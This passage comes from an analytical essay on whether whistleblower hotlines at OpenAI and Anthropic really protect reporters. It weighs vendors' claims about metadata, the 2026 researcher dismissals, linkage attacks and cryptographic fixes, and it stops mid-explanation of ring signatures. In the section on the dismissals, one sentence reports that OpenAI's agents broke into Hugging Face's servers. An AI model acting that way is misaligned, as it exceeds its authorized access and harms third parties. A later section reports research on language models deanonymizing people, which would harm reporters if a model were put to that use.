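A rule against trying to identify a reporter covers every method, but it only works if people obey it. Making it impossible to identify a reporter from metadata stops dishonest people too, but leaves other methods open. OpenAI replaced the first with the second, so a manager there who deduces the author from the contents of a report no longer breaks an explicit ban. OpenAI still promises to "respect your request for anonymity" when someone raises an AI safety concern through the hotline, and its ban on retaliation would apply if the manager acted on the deduction. But it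 could easily have kept the old sentence alongside the new one, which would have protected its staff better.

The new sentence also leaves open whether the vendor records metadata. The phrase "the metadata" suggests that some exists, and if OpenAI knew that its vendor recorded nothing, it could have said so. The wording fits a vendor that keeps a full log and won't hand it over as well as it fits one that records nothing.

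OpenAI also has metadata of its own. The Integrity Line is a page on EQS's website, with OpenAI's name in its address. Suppose an employee opens the page on her work laptop, and OpenAI, like many companies, logs the sites its laptops visit. Encryption hides what she types, but it usually doesn't hide the name of the site. If a report then reaches OpenAI's compliance team at 14:10, and the log shows that two employees opened the page in the previous hour, the anonymity set is two, even though EQS revealed nothing about the reporter except the time of the report.

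OpenAI writes in the policy's terms for Korea that it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. This may mean only that it would ask the person who they are, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if someone who used the Integrity Line anonymously declines to say.

These appear to be the current versions of both policies. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions after the February 2026 edition, the latest on 8 July, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a new reporting policy with them. AIWI found in December 2025 that four other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. Their hotlines may be as good as anyone's, but outsiders have no full policy to examine.

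### What the vendors advertise

Anthropic and OpenAI say little about how their hotlines hide a reporter's identity, so the details have to come from the hotline vendors. The vendors' web pages are advertisements and legal notices, which show what vendors claim but are poor evidence of what happens on their servers. The claims differ a great deal, and reading them all as "anonymous" hides those differences.

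The most modest claim is that nobody asks for a name. NAVEX makes the name optional, and EQS advertises in *Give your people a safe way to speak up*, a page for American customers, that reporters don't need an account. An employee can confirm this by opening the form, but she could still be identified in other ways. Deloitte, which sells a hotline called Conduct Watch, lists "voice data" among the information it handles if the customer switches on voice messages, and a colleague may recognize her voice.

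#### Addresses that vendors say they don't store

A stronger claim is that the vendor stores no IP addresses, which someone with an internet provider's or office network's records can often trace to a household or a particular machine. Every device that opens a web page sends its IP address so that the website can send the page back. A web hotline therefore has to receive addresses and can at most delete them afterwards.

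NAVEX tells reporters that EthicsPoint "strips away Internet addresses" and keeps no internal connection logs that contain them. Customers repeat the claim as fact. For example, George Washington University's *Reporting and EthicsPoint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells staff and students that they can report without the system collecting any identifiable information, "including IP addresses".

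But NAVEX's *Privacy Statement*, updated in September 2025, says in the part about its software that IP addresses "may be automatically collected from users of the Applications" to keep its systems secure. Several things could explain why this differs from what NAVEX tells reporters. The statement covers EthicsPoint as well as products for staff training and company policies, and NAVEX might collect addresses only from people who use those other products. Or its security equipment might record addresses that EthicsPoint itself never stores, in which case the denial about "internal" logs would be true, but reporters' addresses would still be recorded. The page for reporters has no date, so it may also be out of date.

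In an older privacy statement, updated in September 2014, NAVEX Global (2013) included a separate entry for hotline users, promising not to automatically collect any personally identifying information from them. The 2025 statement has no such entry. An employee who carefully read both of NAVEX's current pages would not know whether NAVEX would have her address.

EQS is more emphatic, promising on its main sales page no IP logging, no "device fingerprinting" (recognising a device by its combination of settings) and "no metadata collection". Since OpenAI's Integrity Line runs on EQS's system, this would be the best possible support for OpenAI's claim. But on its American page, EQS promises only no metadata collection "tied to a reporter's identity", which leaves room for collecting other metadata.

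The American wording is easier to believe. The time a report arrives is metadata, and EQS advertises that it timestamps every action from receipt onwards. OpenAI needs the arrival time because it aims to acknowledge reports within two business days. NAVEX must record times as well, because it tells reporters that fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours. A stored time isn't "tied" to anyone's identity until somebody compares it with a list of who visited the site.

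On NAVEX's page for reporters, an imaginary employee asks whether her company's record of the websites her PC connects to will identify her. NAVEX replies that EthicsPoint keeps no connection logs, "so no information linking your PC to EthicsPoint is available". This doesn't answer her question about her employer's log, though NAVEX does go on to suggest using a computer outside the workplace. Rohde & Schwarz, a German electronics company that uses EQS, tells its staff more directly that complete anonymity depends on where they open the link.

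#### Information that the vendor holds back

Some vendors hold identifying information and promise to keep it from the employer. EY, the accounting firm, uses NAVEX for its own staff hotline. A reporter who wants to know when EY has replied can leave an email address, which EY says "will be held by NAVEX" and not included in the report. This means she doesn't have to keep logging in to look for questions, but it gives her only confidentiality, because she relies on NAVEX to keep her address from EY.

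Deloitte's position is harder to classify. It says that Conduct Watch uses a visitor's IP address, browser details and time of access only to set up a secure connection, and that the platform doesn't process them, so nobody can identify the visitor. If Deloitte discards the information as soon as it makes the connection, this protects the visitor as well as not storing it would. If another part of Deloitte's systems keeps a copy, Deloitte is withholding the information and could later be made to produce it.

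NAVEX also says it is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity". This is a rule against looking for the reporter's identity, like the one OpenAI had in 2024, except that the vendor made it. The reporter isn't a party to the contract, so she would probably struggle to enforce it, and she is unlikely to see it.

NAVEX's public statements about its contracts give a reporter little assurance. NAVEX says its business customers decide what personal information its software collects and how long NAVEX keeps it. Unless the law forbids it, NAVEX will "honor and support" a customer's instructions about that information, and it may share the information with the customer if their contract allows. It will also disclose information in response to a court order or subpoena, and it reserves the right to do so in an investigation of suspected illegal activity. These terms don't show that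 NAVEX has ever identified a reporter to a customer, and a particular contract may forbid it completely. But the reporter's protection then depends on an agreement between NAVEX and the employer, the party she wanted protection from.

European law gives people the right to ask a company what information it holds about them and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted. According to the same document, NAVEX forwards such requests to its customer, which is typically the person's employer. If a reporter writes to NAVEX under her own name and asks it to delete her complaint, NAVEX may therefore pass her letter to the employer she was hiding from.

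Whether a vendor stores or discards an address matters most when a court gets involved. A vendor can keep a stored address secret from the employer for years, then have to produce it in a lawsuit over leaked trade secrets, which can't happen if the vendor has discarded every copy. Those copies include backups, which EQS makes daily and stores for several years in different data centres. This helps protect evidence, but if an engineer switched on address logging by mistake for one week, copies of the log might survive long after somebody corrected the mistake.

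#### Reports that the vendor can't read

Some vendors claim that encryption prevents them from reading reports. NAVEX sells a second hotline, WhistleB, with "customer-controlled encryption", and says that neither it nor its suppliers can access sensitive customer data. EQS says that it "can at no time access" the data of customers or whistleblowers.

If the employer, as the vendor's customer, controls the encryption, it can read the report and the vendor can't. This prevents the vendor's employees from leaking the report's contents, but the reporter's main worry is that her employer will work out who she is, and the employer still receives the full text. NAVEX claims that WhistleB's encryption "guarantees technical anonymity for whistleblowers", but encrypting a report's contents doesn't hide who sent it. A vendor that can't read the report may still know which address it came from.

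EQS's claim is also hard to reconcile with the AI features it advertises, which transcribe voice recordings, translate and summarise reports, and remove personal data. Software has to read a report to summarise it. Perhaps EQS runs these features in a system that its staff can't enter, so that "EQS can't access" means "no person at EQS can access". Customers can also leave the features switched off, since EQS describes them as fully configurable. EQS attributes its lack of access to its encryption algorithms and SSL certificates, but SSL only protects data on its way between the reporter's browser and the server, and doesn't limit what the server's operator can do with the data once it arrives.

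The feature that removes personal data could help some reporters. NAVEX warns them against identifying themselves with phrases like "In my 33 years", and software might catch such a phrase when a tired employee misses it. But EQS says that its AI removes personal data "while preserving investigation context", and that context is what gives away a reporter who is one of eight people who knew about a safety evaluation. EQS also offers "human review" of the software's work, so presumably somebody reads the original report.

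#### Certificates

Vendors also point to certificates, which are supposed to show that an outsider has checked. EQS and its data centres have certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation identifies and controls information security risks. A vendor that kept a well-guarded list of every reporter's address could therefore qualify. EQS advertises "ISO 27001-certified encryption" in its price list, but certification under the standard covers a management system, not encryption. NAVEX says only that WhistleB's management system "complies with" ISO 27001, and the certificates it lists on the same page belong to Microsoft, whose cloud service WhistleB runs on.

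EQS also has the accounting firm PwC audit the Integrity Line every year under ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking claims about things other than financial accounts. EQS says the audit covers how it processes and protects personal data. This is closer to what a reporter needs to know, because an IP address can be personal data, but EQS doesn't say in its public description whether PwC tested the promise to discard addresses. EQS also hires outside testers to try to break into the system, which helps a reporter judge the risk from hackers more than the risk from EQS itself.

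EQS claims that its privacy protections are "independently verifiable — not a marketing claim". This is the closest any vendor comes to the language of the 2024 letter. The sentence appears on a marketing page, with no explanation of who could verify the protections or how.

| What the vendor claims | Who could still identify the reporter | What kind of protection it is |
|---|---|---|
| It asks for no name | Anyone with her address, her voice or a revealing report | Very little by itself |
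| It stores no network address | The employer, from its own logs or from the report | Anonymity towards the vendor and the courts, if true |
| It stores an address or email and withholds it | The vendor, and anyone who can compel or persuade it | Confidentiality held by the vendor |
| It promises not to pursue her identity | The vendor, if it breaks the promise | Confidentiality held by the vendor |
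| It can't read the report | The employer, who can | Secrecy of the contents, not of the sender |
| It has a certificate | Depends on what the certifier examined | Evidence for one of the other claims, at best |

Keeping a report confidential with a vendor can still be an improvement. An employee of a company with a vindictive head of research may reasonably prefer that a stranger in another city has her email address. But she should know that the process is confidential, and that the vendor's staff can identify her instead of the two investigators who would otherwise have known her name.

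### Who receives the report

A hotline could hide the sender's identity perfectly and still deliver the report to the wrong person. The 2024 letter named the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation as recipients.

OpenAI's compliance team manages the Integrity Line and reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts. It may decide that the right people are already dealing with a concern, or escalate it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. In misconduct cases it may also notify the board's Audit Committee. So the board can hear of an anonymous concern only if company employees decide that it should. In Saunders's good example, by contrast, every board member got the report at the same time as everyone else.

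OpenAI tells its staff that they can go to outside authorities without informing the company first. It lists several, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. It also mentions the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and of breaches of California's law on transparency in frontier AI. This is an improvement on the agreements that provoked the letter. But the Integrity Line doesn't pass reports on to those authorities. An employee who wants a regulator to know has to report again through another channel and assess that channel's anonymity from scratch.

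No independent organisation receives reports from the Integrity Line. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it repeated that its confidentiality agreements prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. An outside expert could hardly evaluate a worrying test result without hearing details that OpenAI might call a trade secret.

Anthropic's channel is narrower. AIWI reports that under the December 2025 policy, concerns go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, and that concerns about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president. If the hotline works as Anthropic claims, it corrects one of the two faults in Saunders's bad example, because Kaplan can't tell who is calling. But he is still one executive who could, in principle, keep an embarrassing report to himself.

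The vendor is not the independent organisation the signatories wanted, even though it is outside the company and every report passes through it. They wanted an organisation that understood the subject and, in Saunders's version, could warn the public. A vendor can't do that if it can't read the reports, and if it can read them, it still has a contract with the company they are about.

Neither hotline meets the letter's standard for the "adequate process" that employees should have to try before going public. Either might be adequate for reporting a colleague's expense fraud, the sort of problem hotline vendors built their products for.

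### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The lack of an outside recipient became a public issue on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization", according to the report as quoted by Common Dreams. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI did not identify the organisation or the information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

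OpenAI rejects that description. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They gave no further details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

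The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job. The *Journal* did not report that the dismissals were connected to that investigation, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes.

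*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives more of the researchers' side. Koch works with AIWI, and all three are open critics of OpenAI. The piece quotes the researchers' letter, in which they deny that any of them dealt with outside parties "outside the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

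Too little of the evidence is public for outsiders to tell which account is right. Either way, the case doesn't show that an anonymous channel failed. Nobody involved has claimed that any of the three used the Integrity Line or sent an anonymous report, and the three say their contacts with outside groups were part of their ordinary work.

The case does show how risky it can be for an employee to take a concern to an outside expert herself. The Integrity Line won't pass it on to one. If she approaches an expert under her own name, she may lose her job over how she handled the information, and she may not know beforehand what the company allows. In the same statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company. These assessors could become the expert recipient the letter asked for, but OpenAI did not say whether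 employees could contact them anonymously.

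## The view that reports must not be linkable

The hotlines at OpenAI and Anthropic don't pass reports on to regulators or outside experts, so an employee who wants all of them to hear her concern has to report it more than once. If none of her reports carries her name and no recipient keeps her network address, her employer may still be able to identify her by combining two of the reports, even if it couldn't from either one alone.

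This danger supports the view that an anonymous process must not only leave the name off a report but also prevent the employer from linking the report to anything that identifies its author, such as another report, her writing style, or an auditor's visit a week later.

Pfitzmann and Hansen call two items unlinkable only if an adversary can't tell whether they are related, so learning that two reports came from *different* people also breaks unlinkability. The harm from a link comes from combining it with what the adversary already knows, since a link doesn't identify anyone by itself. For example, an eavesdropper might tell from the timing that a string of encrypted messages belongs to one transaction without learning whose it is.

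### What a case number links

A hotline that gives a reporter a case number and password gives her a pseudonym. How much the pseudonym reveals depends on how widely she uses it, and Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish five kinds of pseudonym on that basis. The examples from reporting are added here.

| Kind of pseudonym | How its holder uses it | Example in reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Person | In place of her name, in many settings | A staff number |
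| Role | For one role, with anyone | One nickname for all her whistleblowing, whoever receives it |
| Relationship | For one recipient, in any role | One hotline login, for her own reports and for evidence in other people's cases |
| Role-relationship | For one role with one recipient | One hotline login for all her own reports |
| Transaction | Once | A new number for each report |

If a whole case counts as one transaction, a case number starts in the last row, because it links only the messages within that case, as intended. But suppose the reporter has a second concern three months later and adds it to the old case because she still has the password. Her case number then moves up a row, and anyone who can read the case knows that one person raised both concerns. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that a pseudonym used for many kinds of activity can become a substitute for the person's name.

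If a hotline numbers its cases in order, a case number by itself can also reveal roughly when the case began. A vendor could fix this in an afternoon by using random numbers, which reveal nothing.

### Two reports and two suspects

Suppose an employee of an AI company with 400 staff sends two reports without giving their name. The first describes a safety evaluation that 12 people knew about, and the second describes a meeting that 9 people attended. Only 2 people both knew about the evaluation and attended the meeting.

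If management can't tell whether the same person wrote both reports, the anonymity set is 12 people for the first report and 9 for the second. If it knows that one person wrote both, she must be one of the 2 people in both sets.

| What management believes | Chance that a given one of the 2 wrote the first report |
|---|---|
| The reports have no known connection | 8.3% |
| One person probably wrote both (70% likely) | 37% |
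| One person certainly wrote both | 50% |
| Different people wrote them | 7.5% |

Even if management is only 70% sure that the reports share an author, each of the two people becomes more than four times as likely as before to have written the first one.

An overlap of 2 isn't unusually small. If the groups of 12 and 9 were random samples of the staff, they would share only 1.2 people on average, including the reporter. Real groups tend to overlap more, because people who work on the same project go to the same meetings, which helps hide the reporter. But a third report would shrink the set again, and it can't grow back because the adversary remembers the earlier reports.

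A mistaken link is dangerous too. If two different people wrote the reports, management may concentrate on two colleagues who wrote neither.

A reporter can link her own reports by reusing a case number or writing "as I reported in March". She can also link them without noticing, through the way she writes. Pfitzmann and Hansen mention similarities in structure, favourite phrases and repeated grammatical mistakes, which a reader can spot without understanding the subject.

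### The timing of messages in one case

A single case can also expose its author, because the adversary learns a little more from each message. Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013), in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, imagine a blogger, Alice, who exposes corruption in her city government. She posts through Tor, a network that hides her IP address, and never writes anything that identifies her. An official she has accused gets a friend at the local internet provider to look up which customers were online at the time of each post.

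Thousands of people may be online during any one post, but every customer except Alice will eventually be offline for one. The list of people who were online every time shrinks until only Alice is left. Wolinsky and colleagues didn't know whether anyone had carried out exactly this attack, but they point out that similar comparisons of hotel guest lists, IP addresses and email accounts exposed the affair between David Petraeus, then director of the CIA, and his biographer.

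An employer that can see when a hotline reporter answers the investigator's questions could narrow down who the reporter is by checking who was at a computer each time. Suppose 12 people could have written the report and each has an even chance of being at a computer at any given moment. After four answers, management would expect fewer than one of the other 11 to have been at a computer every time. In practice it would take more answers, since colleagues keep similar hours.

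Unanswered questions can also help identify the reporter. Suppose management has two equally likely suspects, and no answer came on three days when only one of them was at work. If the reporter can reply only at work, and leaves a question unanswered on half the days when she could reply, the probability that she is the suspect who was at work falls from one half to one in nine, and the probability that she is the colleague who was away rises to eight in nine.

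Wolinsky and colleagues built Buddies, a system that simulates this attack against its own users. If publishing a message would shrink its author's anonymity set too far, Buddies holds the message back. Publishing only when every user is online would protect them perfectly but deliver almost nothing. Publishing once a day is more practical, and it hides an author among everyone who was online at any time that day. Simulations using records of real chat rooms suggested that users could keep worthwhile anonymity sets and still hold a conversation.

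A hotline vendor could easily copy the daily setting by holding messages overnight and delivering them to the employer in the morning. Management would then learn the day of each answer but not the hour. It could still compare the days with the holiday calendar.

### How the contents point to a person

Buddies protects only users who don't reveal their identity in what they write, which is hard for a whistleblower. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reviews cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them, only a small group knew the facts, and sometimes only one person did. Anonymity technology and unlinkability do little for people in that position, because a single report is enough to identify them.

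When a larger group knew the facts, the employer can compare the report with emails and documents its staff have written. This used to take a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can automate much of it. The study took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search then identified 226 of them correctly (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user.

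Another of their tests is closer to whistleblowing. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their model on the 33 who had talked about their past research, and they believe it identified 9. It also named 2 people who didn't fit the transcripts, and gave no answer for the other 22. There was no list of real names to check against, so the 9 matches rest on human judgement. Still, a scientist who describes a project leaves clues like those a reporter leaves when describing an evaluation.

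Language models can also link unsigned texts to each other. Lermen and colleagues' larger tests included matching the earlier and later halves of each Reddit user's history. In these tests, their language-model method found up to 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten of its claimed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none.

These figures probably overstate the risk to a careful writer. The Hacker News users had published links to their own names, so they had little reason to hide. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps separate, and a report is much shorter than years of forum posts. However, an employer has long samples of each suspect's writing and may have only 12 suspects, whereas the researchers' model had to search the whole internet. None of these experiments used real whistleblower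 reports, so it is hard to say which differences matter more.

A reporter could disguise her style by having software rewrite her report. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* argues that such protection has to be based on everything an author has released under one account, and proposes choosing the rewritten texts together.

That 2026 paper is about pseudonymous accounts online, but the point also applies to reports. Two reports that each look unremarkable can still share an odd example or a rare technical term. Rewriting also can't remove the facts that made the report worth sending.

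### When an audit reveals the report

A recipient can reveal that a report exists by acting on it. Richter and Kusner address this problem by making an auditor's choices partly random. In their model, the auditor receives reports about several organisations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The organisations see only those choices.

Their standard of protection is $(0,\delta)$-differential privacy. Take any set $A$ of possible sequences of audits, such as all those in which the auditor visits a certain company in March. One report may change the probability of $A$ by at most $\delta$:

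$$\Pr[A \text{ with the report}] \le \Pr[A \text{ without it}] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged.

This limits how well the organisation can guess. Suppose it starts at even odds and guesses "she reported" whenever it sees some suspicious pattern of audits. Let $h$ be how often the pattern appears when she did report, and $f$ how often it appears when she didn't. The organisation is right with probability

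$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-f) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\delta}{2}.$$

This is why its advantage is at most $\delta/2$, or 0.05 when $\delta$ is 0.1. The limit is lower if the organisation was already fairly sure either way, because it had less to learn.

If one person files $k$ reports, the limit rises to $k\delta/2$. Three reports at $\delta = 0.1$ give an advantage of up to 0.15, so an organisation that began at even odds could be right 65% of the time. An auditor who wants to promise everybody the same protection therefore has to cap the number of reports per person. But a reporter can work out her own risk without the cap, since she knows how many reports she has sent.

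#### Why choosing at random works badly

A simple way to hide the reason for an audit is to sometimes choose the organisation at random. With probability $p$ the auditor picks one of $C$ organisations at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the most reports. This adapts randomized response, a survey method in which a die roll sometimes determines the answer.

Richter and Kusner prove that it can't work well. Imagine that the auditor has no reports at all, so every organisation has a $1/C$ chance of an audit. Then one report arrives about one company. Its chance rises to $(1-p) + p/C$. The increase is $(1-p)(1-1/C)$, which can't exceed $\delta$, so

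$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\delta C}{C-1}.$$

With 10 organisations and $\delta = 0.1$, about 89% of the choices must be random. The auditor would then pick the most-reported organisation at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even if that organisation has a hundred reports against it and the others have none.

#### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner propose adding the randomness to the number of reports instead. The auditor keeps a running count for each organisation, adds random noise to it, and audits the organisation with the highest noisy count. The auditor then resets that organisation's count to zero and starts again with fresh noise. A big enough lead in reports can outweigh the noise, whereas under randomized response the size of the lead makes no difference.

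The auditor can't simply add new noise at each step, because an observer could average it out over time. The paper uses a recent technique that correlates the noise across steps, so the amount needed grows very slowly with the number of steps. At $\delta = 0.1$, going from 100 audit decisions to 1,000 raises the basic noise setting only from 6.3 to 7.2. Halving $\delta$, which gives stronger privacy, roughly doubles the noise.

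In simulations with between 5 and 200 organisations, the counting method's errors fell quickly as the most-reported organisation's lead grew, while randomized response barely improved. In a longer simulation with 50 organisations and 1,000 decisions, the counting method stayed close to an auditor who ignored privacy and always chose the highest count. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged randomized response, which the authors set to choose at random more than 99.9% of the time. But even the least random setting their theorem could allow would have missed the most-reported organisation at least 88% of the time.

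The longer simulation also assumed about 10,800 reports in total, and an auditor of AI companies may get very few. Suppose there are 10 companies, each has gone 100 steps since its last audit, and only one has any reports. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the paper's formulas imply these approximate chances that the auditor picks that company:

| Reports against the company | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
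| 3 | 15% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 90% |

This weakness follows from the privacy standard. If one report can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1, a lone employee who has seen something terrible can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. Her report is deniable because it has so little effect. That limit may work well for routine complaints, but it works poorly for a single credible warning of a catastrophe.

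Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an auditor could instead visit all of them on a fixed schedule. The companies would then learn nothing from a visit about who had reported. The auditor could use the reports to decide what to examine, though a company might also be able to identify the reporter from that choice. Richter and Kusner allow a team or a safety process to count as a separate audit target, which would extend their guarantee to some of those choices but also spread the same few reports over more targets.

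Richter and Kusner's guarantee depends on an auditor who sees every report and never leaks the counts. The reporter has deniability against her employer, however closely it examines the audits, but only confidentiality against the auditor. Some earlier proposals scramble each report before the auditor sees it. Richter and Kusner think a method of that kind would probably work without a trusted auditor, but they haven't tested their own method with data from real audits.

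### Following up a report that stands alone

One objection to unlinkable reports is that they are hard to act on. If an investigator can't connect a second message to the first, he can't ask the reporter which version of the evaluation results she saw and know that the answer came from her.

Using a separate pseudonym for each case solves most of this. The investigator can still talk with the reporter about each case, and management can't use the case numbers to link the group of 12 to the group of 9. The reporter has to avoid adding new concerns to an old case, and the hotline could help by offering a new number whenever she raises a new subject.

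Keeping reports separate works less well when one concern builds on another. Suppose a reporter says that managers misdescribed an evaluation, and later finds that somebody has deleted the logs. Her second report makes little sense without the first. She can link them by logging in to the old case and giving the new case's number, but she can't unlink them afterwards. So it seems right for cases to start separate and for the reporter to decide whether to join them.

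Sometimes a reporter may want a second investigator to know that the first confirmed she works at the company, without learning that she wrote the earlier report. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe pseudonyms, based on an idea from David Chaum, that let a person transfer a certified attribute from one pseudonym to another without revealing that the same person holds both.

The investigator's questions can also reach the reporter without a login. A hotline could send all its encrypted replies to every employee, which would hide whom each reply is for, and only the reporter would have the key to hers. There would then be no record of who came back to read a reply, but she would still need a way to send her answer.

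It also matters who can see the links. An investigator at an independent organisation could know that two cases are linked and keep this from the employer. At a company hotline, the people who read the cases work for the employer, so the employer can use any link they can see.

### One person or several?

Unlinkable reports create another problem for the recipient, who can't tell whether five reports come from five employees or from one employee with a grudge. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for journalists, who have to watch for bogus sources sent to discredit them. They consider it the most neglected of the problems that technology might help with. One suggestion they make is that the source send a photo of her identity card in a disappearing message. The journalist then knows who she is, so she has confidentiality at best.

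The number of authors may not matter much if the recipient can check the reports. A document that proves managers changed a result proves it whether one person sends it or five. But the number matters a lot to an auditor who counts reports. In the example with 10 companies, one person who filed 20 reports would bring the auditor to her employer about two-thirds of the time.

A cap on reports per person would prevent this. Enforcing it seems to require knowing which reports share an author, but cryptography offers a way around that. Pfitzmann and Hansen list schemes that limit each person to a fixed number of pseudonyms. Linkable ring signatures let a member of a group sign anonymously while showing whether two signatures came from the same member, but not who that member is. With one pseudonym per employee per topic, five reports on a topic would have to come from five employees. Somebody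 would have to define the topics, though. If they are too broad, an employee can't raise a second, different concern, and if they are too narrow, one person can still file many reports.

Such a proof tells the adversary that the authors are different people, so it gives up some unlinkability. In the example with 12 and 9 possible authors, this does no harm, and it slightly lowers the suspicion on the two people in both groups, from 8.3% to 7.5%. But suppose six people knew about an evaluation and four of them reported it. Without the proof, management might think one person wrote all four reports, and give each of the six a one-in-six chance of being that person. With the proof, management knows that four of the six are reporters, so each has a two-in-three chance of being one.

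An investigator has good reason to want to know how many different people reported, because four independent witnesses are much more convincing than one. Management does not need that number during the investigation, and a channel that proves the reports come from different people should show the proof only to the investigator.

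## What the person reporting can verify

A hotline operator can promise to keep cases separate, delay its replies and discard network addresses, but the employee who uses the hotline usually can't see whether it does so. On the strictest reading of the 2024 letter, only a check she can make herself would count. Otherwise she has to trust an auditor, whom the company probably pays, or a regulator. If she relies on a regulator, she also has to hope that nobody has changed the server since the inspection. She has more to lose than either of them, and she can't take a report back once she has sent it.

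The person reporting can check some parts of a channel herself, but she can't be expected to verify all of it, since she relies on a laptop that someone else built.

### From her laptop to the investigator

| Part of the channel | What she can find out | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Her device | Whether it belongs to her or her employer | Whether a work device has hidden monitoring software |
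| The form | What it asks for and what she can leave blank | What else the operator could combine with her answers |
| Her browser | What it sends, and to whose servers | What those servers keep |
| The server | Its code, if the operator publishes it | Whether it runs that code, and what is in its logs and backups |
| The readers | Their job titles, if the policy gives them | Who really opens the report, and whom they tell |

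The person reporting can use her browser's developer tools to list the requests that a page makes. She can then see whether the form contacts her employer's servers, loads another company's tracking script or stores a cookie. But she can't see whether the server kept her network address. Deletion is even harder to check, because a server that has erased a record looks the same from outside as one that still has it.

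Checking can also expose her, since her employer may log an hour spent on the hotline's website from a work laptop. Privacy tools can single her out too. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues give the example of a document that only six people can open. If the other five never use the messaging app Signal, using it might be unwise for her. They warn that Tor can shrink her anonymity set in the same way if the adversary monitors her network. An unsigned letter from a distant town is also risky, since printers can leave marks that identify the printer used. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues reviewed newspapers' guides for sources, and none seemed to help a source work out her anonymity set.

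The best checks are ones the person reporting can make at home without asking anyone, or ones that all staff make routinely.

### What published code adds

If an operator publishes its code, anyone can look for a line that records addresses. The code for SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents, is public, and *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents an encryption design for it that other researchers can examine. But an operator could publish one program and run another, and the published code would not reveal this.

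Reproducible builds help a reporter check software that she installs herself. When a developer converts source code into a file that a computer can run, he or she could add something that isn't in the source code. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who converts the same code gets an identical file. An expert can do this and publish the file's hash, a short fingerprint, which the reporter can compare with the hash of her own download. She still has to trust her device and whoever read the code. This doesn't work well for a web form, because the server sends the page again on each visit and could send her a different version.

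*Remote attestation* helps the employee check what program the server is running. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to see into. The processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The employee's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code. If they match, she can rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator's word. That is an improvement, though researchers have broken such chips more than once. The operator may also have an ordinary machine in front of the server, and that machine can log every connection.

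*CoverDrop*, a system for contacting journalists through a news app, uses sealed hardware of this kind to mix messages. The other readers' apps send decoy traffic, so connecting to the server doesn't show that someone is a source.

### How one of 400 employees can sign a report

A different approach is to design the channel so that anonymity doesn't depend on the recipient's conduct. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) showed how to do this with a *ring signature*. In its example, a cabinet member wants to leak a story about the prime minister. The journalist needs to know that the story comes from the cabinet, but an ordinary digital signature would identify the leaker, and an unsigned message wouldn't prove where it came from.

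Suppose each of an AI company's 400 employees has a *public key*, which anyone may see, and a matching *secret key*. Anyone can scramble a number with a person's public key, but only that person can unscramble it. To sign a report $m$, an employee's software takes these steps:

1. It computes $k = h(m)$, where $h$ is a public hash function. If anyone alters the report, $k$ changes.
2. It picks a random starting number $v$.
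3. For each of her 399 colleagues, it picks a random number $x_i$ and scrambles it with that colleague's public key to get $y_i$.
4. It works out the one value of $y$ in her own position that satisfies an equation called the ring equation.
5. It unscrambles that value with her secret key, which gives her own $x$.
6. It attaches to the report the 400 public keys, $v$, and all 400 values of $x$.

For a ring of three people, the ring equation is

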